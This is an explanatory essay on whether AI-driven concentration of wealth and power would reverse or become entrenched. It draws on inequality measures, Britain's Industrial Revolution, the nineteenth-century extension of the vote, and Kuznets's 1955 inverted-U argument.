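# Would AI-driven concentration of wealth and power correct itself or become entrenched?

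## What self-correction would mean and how concentration is measured

Economists have long argued about whether inequality of income and wealth has a natural course. In 1955 the American economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality rises in the early stages of a country's growth and later falls, an inverted U now called the Kuznets curve. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. If AI makes a small group very rich, this might set off forces that bring the group's share back down, or the group might keep its gains and add to them.

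To judge whether AI-driven concentration of wealth and power would correct itself or become entrenched, one has to know when concentration fell in the past, what made it fall, and whether the same causes could still work once machines can do what workers do. In a speech titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) described one future in which AI gives millions of people skills that used to take an expensive education, and another in which a few AI firms dominate the market and the returns go mainly to their owners. Barr thought it impossible to say yet which was more likely.

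### Income, wealth and top shares

Income is what a person receives over a year from work, property and government payments. Wealth is everything a person owns on a given day, minus debts. A young surgeon with student loans can have a large income and no wealth, while a retired farmer may have little income and substantial wealth. But wealth produces income, and saved income becomes wealth, so the gap between people who already own assets that are rising in value and people who live on wages tends to widen.

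The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the part of all income or wealth that goes to a fixed group such as the richest tenth or the richest 1 percent. *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report, estimates that the top tenth of the world's adults receive 53 percent of income and own 75 percent of wealth, while the poorer half receive 8 percent of income and own 2 percent of wealth. For the United States, David Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent's share, 32.5 percent, is the highest since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, and that the bottom half hold 2.3 percent. CBS News had reported a top 1 percent share of 31.7 percent for the third quarter of 2025, which was already a record and roughly equal to the share held by the bottom 90 percent.

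The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that these numbers start from quarterly totals for all households, which the Fed divides up using a survey it runs every three years. The Fed interpolates between surveys and forecasts after the latest one, so the broad level is more trustworthy than a move of half a point in recent quarters.

Whether inequality appears to be rising or falling can also depend on which groups are compared. Since 1980, according to the World Inequality Lab, the incomes of the world's poorer half have grown by 1.8 percent a year, faster than those of the top tenth (1.2 percent) but slower than those of every group from the top 0.1 percent upward. American wealth shows a similar split within the top 1 percent. Mia Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, found that the wealth of the top 0.1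 percent had more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent had grown by 68 percent.

### The Gini coefficient and what counts as income

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole population. It is the average gap in income or wealth between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell puts the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. On those figures, the average gap between two random Americans is 84 percent of the mean for income and 150 percent of the mean for wealth.

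Very different societies can have the same Gini coefficient. If a tenth of the people split 46 percent of all income equally and everyone else splits the rest equally, the Gini is 0.36. It is also 0.36 if the richer half gets 86 percent and the poorer half 14 percent, with income split equally within each half. Anyone worried about a small class of AI owners therefore needs to look at the share of income going to the top as well.

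Both measures depend on what the statistician counts. In *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*, Christopher Rugaber (2026) explains that the US Census Bureau counts cash income, including investment income and Social Security, but not food aid or Medicaid. By that count, households in the top tenth had a little over 13 times the income of those in the bottom tenth in 2025. Household surveys capture the richest people poorly, so the Gini series in Our World in Data's *Income inequality* (2026) also draws on tax records and national accounts.

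Tax records can also show a jump in inequality when little has changed in the economy. *Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* (Chancel, Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened after the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top personal tax rate below the corporate rate. Many companies changed their legal form so that profits would go straight to their owners, and inequality in the tax data jumped over the next two years. To avoid such false jumps, the guidelines count companies' retained profits as shareholders' income.

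Even this broader definition would miss much of an AI fortune. A founder whose unlisted company grows tenfold in value may draw a modest salary, and a company that spends everything on expansion has no profits to retain. Chancel and colleagues leave out most other capital gains because they are not part of national income. The founder's gain therefore appears in wealth statistics but hardly at all in income statistics.

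### Labor share, capital share and who owns the capital

Economists also divide income by its source, regardless of who receives it. The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent.

The line between labor and capital income is partly a convention. A self-employed plumber's earnings, for example, pay for both the plumber's hours and the van. Chancel and colleagues assign 60 percent of such income to labor and 40 percent to capital, but concede that there is "no single correct answer". Deducting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment also lowers the measured capital share. Trammell puts that share at 20 to 40 percent historically in developed countries, and as high as 44 percent recently for US business outside farming.

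A high capital share would do nothing to make people unequal if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Concentrated ownership does little for income inequality, in turn, if the thing owned earns little. Trammell's example is carrots: two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's, and this adds very little to inequality in the country as a whole. A large effect on incomes needs both conditions at once, and the arithmetic is short:

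top group's share of all income = (its share of labor income × the labor share) + (its share of capital income × the capital share)

Suppose the top tenth receives 30 percent of labor income and 70 percent of capital income. If capital earns 40 percent of all income, the group's share of the total is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.46, or 46 percent. If capital instead earns 60 percent, and everyone's portions of labor and capital income stay the same, the group's share is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54 percent. The group's share rises by 8 percentage points even though no assets change hands.

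The table repeats the sum for other patterns of ownership, with the top tenth's portion of labor income fixed at 30 percent throughout.

| Top tenth's portion of capital income | Its share of all income when capital earns 40% | when capital earns 60% | when capital earns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Wider ownership can more than offset a rising capital share. If the top tenth's portion of capital income fell from 70 to 50 percent while capital's share of all income rose from 40 to 60 percent, the top tenth's share of all income would fall from 46 to 42 percent. If ownership stayed the same, the top tenth would receive at least 54 percent. Its share could be higher because, as capital income grows, some owners with low wages would overtake well-paid people with little property and replace them in the top tenth.

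Trammell extends this reasoning to the case where capital earns all income. If all Americans held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would then rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the figure for wealth. But the poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, while the richest tenth own 93 percent of the publicly traded stock that households hold. If AI raised the return on stock but not on a cheap house in Kansas City, the richest tenth's share of capital income would rise along with capital's share of total income.

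Ownership brings power as well as income. Trammell points out that a few people who owned most of a country's capital would have political and military power that carrot growers lack, even if capital's share of income were low. There is no equivalent of the Gini coefficient for that kind of power, so the evidence has to come from what the rich, and everyone else, get from governments.

### How concentration comes down

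In Trammell's account, markets can reduce capital owners' share of income because capital needs workers to use it. When the rich save and invest, they add to the stock of capital, but each additional machine per worker is less useful than the one before, just as a third hammer does not help a person with two hands. The return on capital therefore falls. Workers become more valuable because each has more equipment to use, so wages rise. If the stock of capital doubles and the return on each unit drops by more than half, capital owners as a group earn less than before, and their share of income falls.

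Self-correction can also come through politics. People who have lost ground may vote for taxes on the rich or for public schools, form unions, or press for wider ownership. They act through existing institutions and in response to the concentration itself.

Then there is destruction. War, plague and the collapse of states can wipe out fortunes or the claims that fortunes rest on.

A fall in the concentration of wealth or power is self-correction only if the earlier rise caused it and it came through markets or ordinary politics. A war might level fortunes just as thoroughly, but someone who expects AI-driven inequality to end in a war does not expect it to correct itself. A plague that kills a third of the workforce raises the survivors' wages through the labor market, but the earlier concentration of wealth did not cause the plague. Inequality may well provoke revolutions, but they are not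 ordinary politics, and much of their leveling is destruction. Wartime taxes are the hardest to classify. A government may tax the rich because it needs money for the army, because voters already wanted the rich to pay more, or for both reasons.

These distinctions affect how to interpret the historical record. In the World Inequality Lab's series, the top 1 percent's share of world income peaked around 1910, declined until the 1970s and then rose again. The period of decline included two world wars, the growth of the welfare state and a great accumulation of capital. Identifying the cause of the decline requires evidence beyond the top share itself.

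Turnover among the richest people need not reduce concentration. Some heirs squander fortunes while founders of new companies make them. This weakens the position of particular families, but the richest 1 percent can hold the same share of wealth throughout.

### What "entrenched" can mean

In the mildest sense, self-correction would mean only that inequality stops rising, even if it stays very high. Trammell imagines an economy in which machines do all the work and everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. Income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, far above the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

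Entrenchment can also mean that concentration rises without limit. This happens if the rich persistently save more, or earn better returns, than everyone else. If one fortune compounds at 5 percent a year and another at 3 percent, the ratio of the first to the second doubles about every 36 years for as long as those rates hold. The Gini coefficient detects this poorly because it cannot go above 1. The ratio of the largest fortunes to the median one would show it better.

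The World Inequality Lab estimates that billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8 percent a year over the past three decades, compared with 3.4 percent for the poorer half of the world's population. But some of the richest people in 2025 were not among the richest in 1995, so the difference reflects both the compounding of old fortunes and the arrival of new ones.

In the most serious sense, inequality is entrenched when people have lost the means to reverse it, which may have little to do with how high it is. The rich might control policy so thoroughly that no vote could affect their position. In an extreme case that Trammell raises, a ruling elite might command a robotic military and have no need of popular support. A country with a Gini coefficient of 0.95 and working elections could still decide to reduce inequality through taxes. Inequality would be more entrenched in a country with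 a much lower Gini whose citizens had no remaining way to change policy.

### Assisted work and full automation

The answer may depend on how much AI can do without people. If it remains an assistant, the economy will still need workers. Barr cites an experiment in which professionals finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with AI and did them 18 percent better, with the largest improvements among those who had done worst without it. Trammell accepts that if labor remains a bottleneck for some important goods and services, demand for it could soar and labor's share of income could even rise. Workers who are needed can also refuse to work, which gives them political leverage.

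Full automation is a state in which machines can do all productive work at least as cheaply as people. Trammell notes that people might still work, and that their wages might even be very high in absolute terms, although production no longer depended on their labor. An extra robot would not need a worker to operate it, so the return on capital need not fall much as capital accumulates. That removes the mechanism behind the market correction. The critical quantity is then the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers can replace labor with capital.

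The effect on politics is harder to predict. Trammell argues that as long as democracy lasted, redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work. But investors could put robot factories in almost any country, including whichever taxed them least. Some political economists also believe that industrial workers won the vote because the economy depended on them. If so, citizens the economy did not need might have trouble keeping the vote. Even destruction might no longer level fortunes if AI made the world more stable or let the rich control what their descendants did with the money.

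Every recorded fall in concentration happened in an economy that needed workers. Such a fall is evidence about a fully automated economy only to the extent that its cause did not depend on the need for workers.

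## Stalled wages, recovery and the spread of the vote in industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the closest historical case of a technology that enriched owners first and workers later. From the 1760s, manufacturers mechanized spinning and then weaving, and steam engines were used in mines, mills and eventually railways. Ordinary wages hardly rose for several decades. Later in the nineteenth century they rose quickly, and working men also got the vote. Economic historians still disagree about how far workers fell behind in the meantime and why they caught up.

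### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. By Allen's annual growth rates, the pause was worst between 1800 and 1830.

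| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Meanwhile, the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of national income rose from 20 to over 40 percent. Labor's share fell by roughly ten percentage points and returned to its old level around 1900. But according to Allen, capital's share fluctuated around its new level until the First World War, even after wages began to grow again.

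### How high profits could lead to higher wages

Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital. The new inventions let each worker produce more, but only with more machinery, and industrial towns also needed houses and streets. Extra labor was a poor substitute for capital, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at only about 0.2 in 1810. So when productivity growth sped up after 1800, capital became scarce relative to what workers could now do with it, and the return on it rose.

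How much income this shifts depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is a constant, σ, and land is left aside, then

capital's share ÷ labor's share is proportional to (capital ÷ effective labor) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ

where effective labor means the number of workers times their productivity. Suppose capital earns 25 percent of income and then falls 10 percent behind effective labor. With σ at 0.2 the power is −4, and capital's share jumps to 34 percent. With σ at 2 the power is 0.5, and the share slips to 24 percent. Allen used a more flexible formula, but the effect is the same: when capital and labor are poor substitutes, a modest shortage of capital makes its owners much richer.

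Higher profits then financed the investment that let wages recover. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landowners about 14 percent of their rents, so a shift of income toward profits raised national savings. Investment rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology. After that, the capital stock grew as fast as effective labor, and wages kept up with output per worker. Allen calls the rise in inequality "self-extinguishing", and if his account is right, the episode is a clear example of self-correction through markets.

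Allen set the model to match income shares in 1770 and 1860 and the actual path of output, but left the timing of everything else in between free. The model still reproduced both the stall in wages and the recovery, which is a reasonable test of it. With no population growth in the model, the stall disappears, because the country no longer has to equip a growing workforce. Yet the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone cannot explain the stall.

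In the same decades, Britain also opened its market to foreign grain (in 1846), American wheat got cheaper (after 1870), and millions of people emigrated. Allen treats these changes as secondary because the model tracks wages fairly well without them. That shows they need not have been decisive, but it doesn't rule out that they were.

### The dispute over wages

Most of this depends on which wage series is used. The 12 percent figure comes from Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark used a different index of consumer prices and found much faster growth. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) puts wage growth from 1780 to 1840 at 46.5 percent in Clark's series and 35 percent in that of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. It also corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46 to 39 percent. If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output per worker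 over those 60 years, and workers had no shortfall to make up later.

Allen answers that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that even Clark's wage series shows a pause in growth, with a smaller shift of income away from labor. Clark's argument that workers gained the most also depends on slower growth in total income. Allen objects that Clark inferred this slower growth partly from rents on new leases, which rose faster than average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars.

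Crafts raises a different objection, which is stronger because it accepts Allen's figures for money wages. Workers compare their wages with the cost of living, while employers compare them with the prices of what they sell. The employers' comparison, made for the whole economy, determines labor's share of income. The two measures diverged because British exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27.1 percent relative to the cost of living but by 39.8 percent relative to the prices of British output, while output per worker rose by 43.9 percent. Workers' purchasing power therefore grew disappointingly little, even though their share of national income stayed about the same.

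| Estimate | Labor's share, 1800 | Labor's share, 1860 | Capital's share, 1800 | Capital's share, 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8% | 44.4% | 25.9% | 47.1% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 60.2% | 25.9% | 31.3% |
| Clark | 57.7% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 27.2% |

Crafts's figures show capital gaining at the expense of land, whose share fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. Allen's later work, which used tables of social classes from the period, put labor's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. The steep fall in labor's share in his 2009 paper now looks doubtful, but both Allen's and Crafts's figures still show that workers' purchasing power grew slowly before 1830.

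Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why productivity grew so slowly. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, decades after James Watt's patent. If labor's share of income never fell much, Britain's experience is not evidence that a large fall caused by AI would reverse itself.

### Weavers, new tasks and bargaining power

Even if labor as a whole kept its share, some workers were ruined. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the families who wove cotton cloth on handlooms at home. Spinning machines helped them at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton had once taken more than 50,000 hours of labor, but by about 1795 the best machines had cut that to 300, and the plentiful, cheap yarn created work for weavers.

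Then factory owners brought in the power loom. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its purchasing power more than halved. Few weavers could follow the work into the factories, which employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers.

The power loom probably does not account for the whole collapse. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and the good pay of earlier years had helped to more than double the number of handloom weavers since 1788, so some of the fall must have come from more weavers competing for work.

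The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to *Principles of Political Economy* retracting this, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed his mind, although they have no document in which he says so. They pair him with the twentieth-century historian E.P. Thompson, who cared more about control. Weavers at home had chosen their own hours, but owners set the hours in the mills, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote.

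In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, pay recovered after about 1850 for two reasons. Railways, heavy industry and modern manufacturing created new tasks in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, which raised the demand for labor. Unions and wider voting rights then helped workers claim a share of the proceeds. In Allen's model, by contrast, capital accumulation alone raises wages.

The timing of wage growth does not show whether Allen or Acemoglu and Johnson are right. Real wages were already growing between 1830 and 1860, when most workers had no vote, which favors Allen's account. But cotton factory workers, in the country's most mechanized industry, saw little increase in real pay from about 1820 to 1850, which is easier to explain if they lacked bargaining power. New kinds of work may also have spread earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suppose. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class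 families, a group that grew as new tasks multiplied, rose from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers could do as badly as the weavers, or worse, if firms use AI mainly to automate work and watch employees, but are more likely to benefit if firms use it to give people better information and new tasks. They insist that this is a choice, though it remains one only while there are new tasks that people do better than machines.

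### Why an elite might give up the vote

The spread of the vote is harder to explain than the changes in wages, because those who already had the vote could expect to pay more tax if they extended it to others. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the British elite did so because no other promise would have satisfied people who might revolt.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor could overthrow the government only in occasional years, perhaps during a slump. The rich can hand out money when the danger is real, but the poor know that the payments will stop once it has passed, because nothing will then force the rich to continue. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem by letting the majority set taxes even in years when there is no threat of revolt.

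An invented example shows when handouts fail to prevent revolution. Average income is 100, a poor household has 50, and taxes above 40 percent would only drive the rich to hide their capital. A poor household that pays a 40 percent tax and receives an equal share of the revenue ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy nearly half of the economy's capital and leave the household with 60 a year permanently. Democracy would give it 70 every year, so it is better than revolution. Handouts made only in dangerous years would give it 70 in those years and 50 in the others. If people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, such handouts are as good as revolution only when danger returns in at least 47 percent of years.

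A working class that is always ready to revolt may get welfare payments but no real power, because the constant threat of revolt makes its rulers' promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck's government created a welfare state decades before Germany became a democracy in 1919.

Rulers can also send in troops, an option this model leaves out. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) argues that a small concession may look like weakness and encourage bigger demands. In that case the elite has to choose between force and full democracy.

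In the same example, the loyalty of the soldiers matters far more to the elite than their wages. If one household in ten is rich, each rich household has an income of 550 and loses 180 a year forever under democracy. Suppose danger comes in 30 percent of years. If force always works, the elite should be willing to spend up to 537 per rich household, almost a full year's income, each time it is needed. If force costs nothing but the elite loses everything when it fails, a failure rate of 7 percent is enough to make democracy the better choice.

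In *The Political Economy of the Kuznets Curve*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) use the argument to explain why inequality rises and then falls. In their account, industrial growth increases inequality, which leads to unrest and then to democracy, and the new voters demand redistribution. Kuznets had given more weight to workers moving out of farming.

Under the theory, inequality does not have to fall. A country may get stuck in an "autocratic disaster", with high inequality and low output. It may also reach low inequality and high output without democracy. Their earlier paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples. Under threat from communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter, long before either became democratic.

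### The Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884

Parliament widened the vote three times in the nineteenth century. Riots and mass protests preceded the 1832 act. In the "Peterloo Massacre" of 1819, troops broke up a demonstration in Manchester by force. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying he was reforming "to preserve, not to overthrow". In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2017) argues that they misread Grey's statements and made errors in presenting them.

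The 1832 act is an awkward case for the theory. It left the electorate at 813,000 in a country of about 24 million, and it mainly benefited the middle classes. Acemoglu and Robinson concede in a footnote that, in their model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not commit the elite to anything. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would fix this.

The 1867 act fits much better. It raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. A sharp slump had caused hardship, and rioters had filled Hyde Park in July 1866. Lord John Russell had tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but had failed in a Parliament under no pressure to agree. But Chartism, a mass campaign for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, did not win its members the vote at the time. Acemoglu and Robinson offer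 little evidence for 1884, when the electorate doubled, beyond one historian's remark about "the battle out of doors".

Party competition is a serious rival explanation for the 1867 Reform Act. Conservatives under Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, took office as a minority government, and then passed a more radical one. Disraeli may have hoped the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, in 1868, and could have foreseen the loss. Their act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns but by only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strong. In their view, both parties thought reform was unavoidable and fought over its terms.

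Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that a latent threat of violence helped extend the vote in Britain, but they doubt that it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. That seems the fairest reading of the 1867 Reform Act. Popular pressure put reform on the agenda, and party rivalry did much to determine how far it went.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether changing moral ideas or pressure from the middle class explains why more people got the vote. They argue against the first because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany or Sweden became democratic, and against the second because most middle-class politicians in Britain feared workers' votes. They do credit changing values with the extension of the vote to women.

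Redistribution followed the reforms, but slowly. The Education Act of 1870 committed the state to schooling for all, and the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent that year to 100 percent in 1900. The government introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but the First World War took place between those dates.

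The inequality figures fit this sequence only loosely. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a Gini coefficient for England and Wales of 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901. They describe it in one place as measuring income inequality and in another as earnings inequality, and they admit that the data are poor. If the numbers are roughly right, most of the fall came before pensions and social insurance existed. Schooling may have helped, and so may the growing proportion of skilled workers, which they also credit. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality elsewhere either.

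### Why employers and Parliament had to give way

In Allen's account, wages recovered because the owners of new capital had to hire. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 0.2, another mill or railway was worth little without people to run it, so each round of investment made labor scarcer. The new tasks that Acemoglu and Johnson describe also raised demand for workers. Under full automation, investment would no longer make labor scarcer.

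The vote depended on a different kind of strength. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor threaten to seize the capital rather than to stop working. That threat does not depend on employers needing them, but it does depend on their being able to win, which an elite with automated security forces might prevent. Workers whom employers needed could also strike for political demands, as they did in Sweden before the reform of 1909.

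## Kuznets's 1955 argument that inequality rises and then falls

Simon Kuznets tried to explain falling inequality half a century before Allen wrote about Engels' pause, and with much less data. According to Fogel, in *Simon S. Kuznets*, he constructed the first official estimates of American national income in the early 1930s. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1954, published the following March as *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (Kuznets 1955), he asked whether incomes become more or less equal as a country grows richer.

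The inverted U takes up only a few pages of the address. Much of the rest is about forces that increase inequality and what might counteract them.

### Falling top shares in Britain and the United States

Kuznets had figures for the United States, the United Kingdom and parts of Germany, all for income before direct taxes.

| Place | Top 5 percent's share of income |
|---|---|
| United States | 31% in 1929; 20% on average in 1944, 1946, 1947 and 1950 |
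| United Kingdom | 46% in 1880; 43% around 1910–13; 33% in 1929; 31% in 1938; 24% in 1947 |
| Prussia | 26% in 1875; 30% in 1913 |
| Saxony | 34% in 1880; 33% in 1913 |

The share of income that the top lost went to poorer people. The bottom two-fifths of American families saw their share rise from 13.5 to 18 percent. In Britain, the lower 85 percent had 41 to 43 percent of income before the First World War and 55 percent by 1947.

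The figures leave out taxes and government aid, so Kuznets thought the real leveling was greater. But each figure covers a single year, which could make the leveling look greater than it was. In earlier decades, a failed crop could put a normally comfortable family among the poor for that year. If such accidents became rarer, annual figures would show falling inequality even if long-run incomes were as unequal as ever. Kuznets doubted that this could explain so large a fall in the United States, but admitted that his conclusion was partly a matter of judgment. He gave no weight to differences of two or three percentage points.

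Most of the fall in Britain came in two periods that each included a world war. The top 5 percent's share fell by 22 percentage points between 1880 and 1947, with 10 of those points lost between about 1913 and 1929 and 7 between 1938 and 1947. Kuznets blamed war and inflation for the fall in Germany, where they had wiped out large fortunes by the 1920s, and he noted that inequality there was returning to its old level in the 1930s. He did not consider the same explanation for Britain or the United States, although later economists have emphasized it.

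### Why falling inequality was a puzzle

Kuznets thought that inequality should have been rising, because the rich did nearly all the saving. The top 5 percent of Americans did almost two-thirds of personal saving, and the top tenth did close to all of it. Savings were more unequal than wealth, so each year's saving should have made wealth more concentrated, and income from property with it. For example, if the top 5 percent start with half of a country's wealth and do two-thirds of the saving, their share will have risen to 58 percent by the time saving has doubled the country's wealth.

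Growth was also moving people from farms to cities. Average incomes were higher in cities, and the gap was stable or widening because productivity tended to grow faster in urban work. Incomes were also more unequal within cities than within farming. So as the urban share of the population grew, inequality in the country as a whole should have increased.

### Four forces that could offset concentrated saving

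Governments can limit fortunes directly, through inheritance taxes and levies on capital, or indirectly. Inflation reduces the real value of bonds, rent controls hold down landlords' income, and keeping interest rates low to support government debt reduces what savers earn. Kuznets thought such measures reflected how useful a society believed inequality to be. A poor country may tolerate very rich people because it needs their savings for investment. As it grows richer this need fades, and he expected political pressure on top incomes to increase. He thought this would happen in democracies even if nothing else held top incomes down, but it depends on public opinion being able to change the law.

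Population growth can bring new families into the top group. In the countries Kuznets studied, rich families began to limit births before poor ones did. If 1,000 families grow to 2,000 over fifty years, the top 5 percent grows from 50 families to 100. If only 60 of the 2,000 descend from the original 50, other families must fill at least 40 of the 100 places. Kuznets guessed that half or more of the top 5 percent of 1920 came from families that had been lower down in 1870. Newcomers have had less time to accumulate wealth, so the group's share rises less than it would if the old families had filled every place.

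This works only if the population is growing and the poor are increasing in number faster than the rich, through births or through immigrants who start near the bottom. It also doesn't shrink the old fortunes. Kuznets noted that they may keep growing relative to the average income while the families who own them become an ever smaller part of the population.

New industries make old fortunes less important. A family that got rich from canals falls behind when railways grow faster, unless it moves its money in time. Kuznets thought few families managed this for long, and that the great entrepreneurs of his day were rarely the sons of earlier ones. The effect depends on rapid technological change and on heirs who are slow to invest in it. It is much weaker for heirs who can simply buy shares in the new industry.

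New industries can also raise the top group's share of income. Kuznets conceded that newcomers might be further ahead of everyone else than the people they replaced, which would raise that share even as the old families declined. Later in the address, he suggested that the rapid creation of new fortunes had probably helped top incomes in the early phases of industrialization.

The last force concerns what the rich earn from their work, which Kuznets called service income. It made up much of their advantage, and he expected it to grow more slowly than the pay of people below them. One reason is that parents cannot leave exceptional skill, such as a surgeon's, to their children. Another is that much of the growth in average pay came from workers moving to better-paid industries, where top earners already worked. This force therefore depends on top incomes coming largely from work and on better-paid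 industries continuing to hire, and full automation would undermine both conditions.

Kuznets saw all these forces except legislation as results of "the dynamism of a growing and free economic society". He did not claim that they would outweigh the effect of concentrated saving. He wrote that one would need to know much more about their relative strength to tell whether the top share would rise, fall or stay the same.

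### What happens when people move into the rich sector

To study the shift from farming, Kuznets invented a country with two sectors and recalculated its income distribution as people moved from one to the other. He used tables of numbers, but a formula makes the mechanism easier to see. Ignore inequality within each sector, and suppose that a fraction p of people work in the rich sector, where everyone earns k times as much as people in the poor sector. Then

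Gini coefficient = pk/(1 − p + pk) − p

The first term is the rich sector's share of all income, and the p subtracted from it is the sector's share of the population.

| Income in the rich sector, as a multiple of income in the poor sector | 5% of people in the rich sector | 20% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
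| 40 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The top row shows the Kuznets curve in its simplest form, with pay in each sector held constant. With k at 4, the Gini is 0.30 when a fifth of the population is in the rich sector, peaks at 0.33 when a third is, and falls to 0.14 at 80 percent. Kanbur (2017), in *Structural Transformation and Income Distribution*, explains that inequality between the sectors is zero when everyone is in the poor one or everyone is in the rich one, so it has to rise and fall in between. The peak comes at p = 1/(1 + √k), so a wider income gap brings it earlier.

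In the first column, by contrast, no one new joins the rich sector. It stays at 5 percent of the population while its members go from earning 4 times as much as everyone else to earning 40 times as much. The Gini rises from 0.12 to 0.63 without ever falling, and it would approach 0.95 if k kept rising.

So unless the income gap shrinks, the downswing depends on people moving into the rich sector. If the gap is already very wide, that movement takes a while to reduce inequality. With k at 40, the Gini rises at first as more people move in, and it does not drop back below 0.63 until about 32 percent of the population is in the rich sector.

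One of Kuznets's footnotes gives a real example of a closed rich sector. In one year after the Second World War, the non-African minority in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, made up 5 percent of the population and received 57 percent of the income. Its income per person was about 25 times everyone else's, and the Gini coefficient between the two groups was 0.52. Kuznets set such colonies aside when he compared poor countries with rich ones. The only remedy he mentioned for this kind of inequality was independence, a political break rather than a later stage of growth, which might remove the privileged minority.

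The income gap could also shrink, which would lower inequality even if the rich sector stayed small. Kanbur describes how this happens in a 1954 model by the economist Arthur Lewis. Industrialists reinvest their profits and hire workers from the countryside, where labor is so plentiful that wages do not rise. Profits grow faster than wages until the surplus of workers runs out, and then employers have to pay more. But this too requires the rich sector to hire many people.

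*Does the Kuznets Curve still matter 70 years on?*, a blog post from the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, argues that new technologies are unlikely to create as many jobs as East Asia's manufacturing boom did in the 1970s and 1980s. It suggests that automated services and tools like ChatGPT could weaken the link between technical progress and lower inequality. A shortage of new jobs would matter less if people could join the rich sector as owners.

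### Why the urban poor gained

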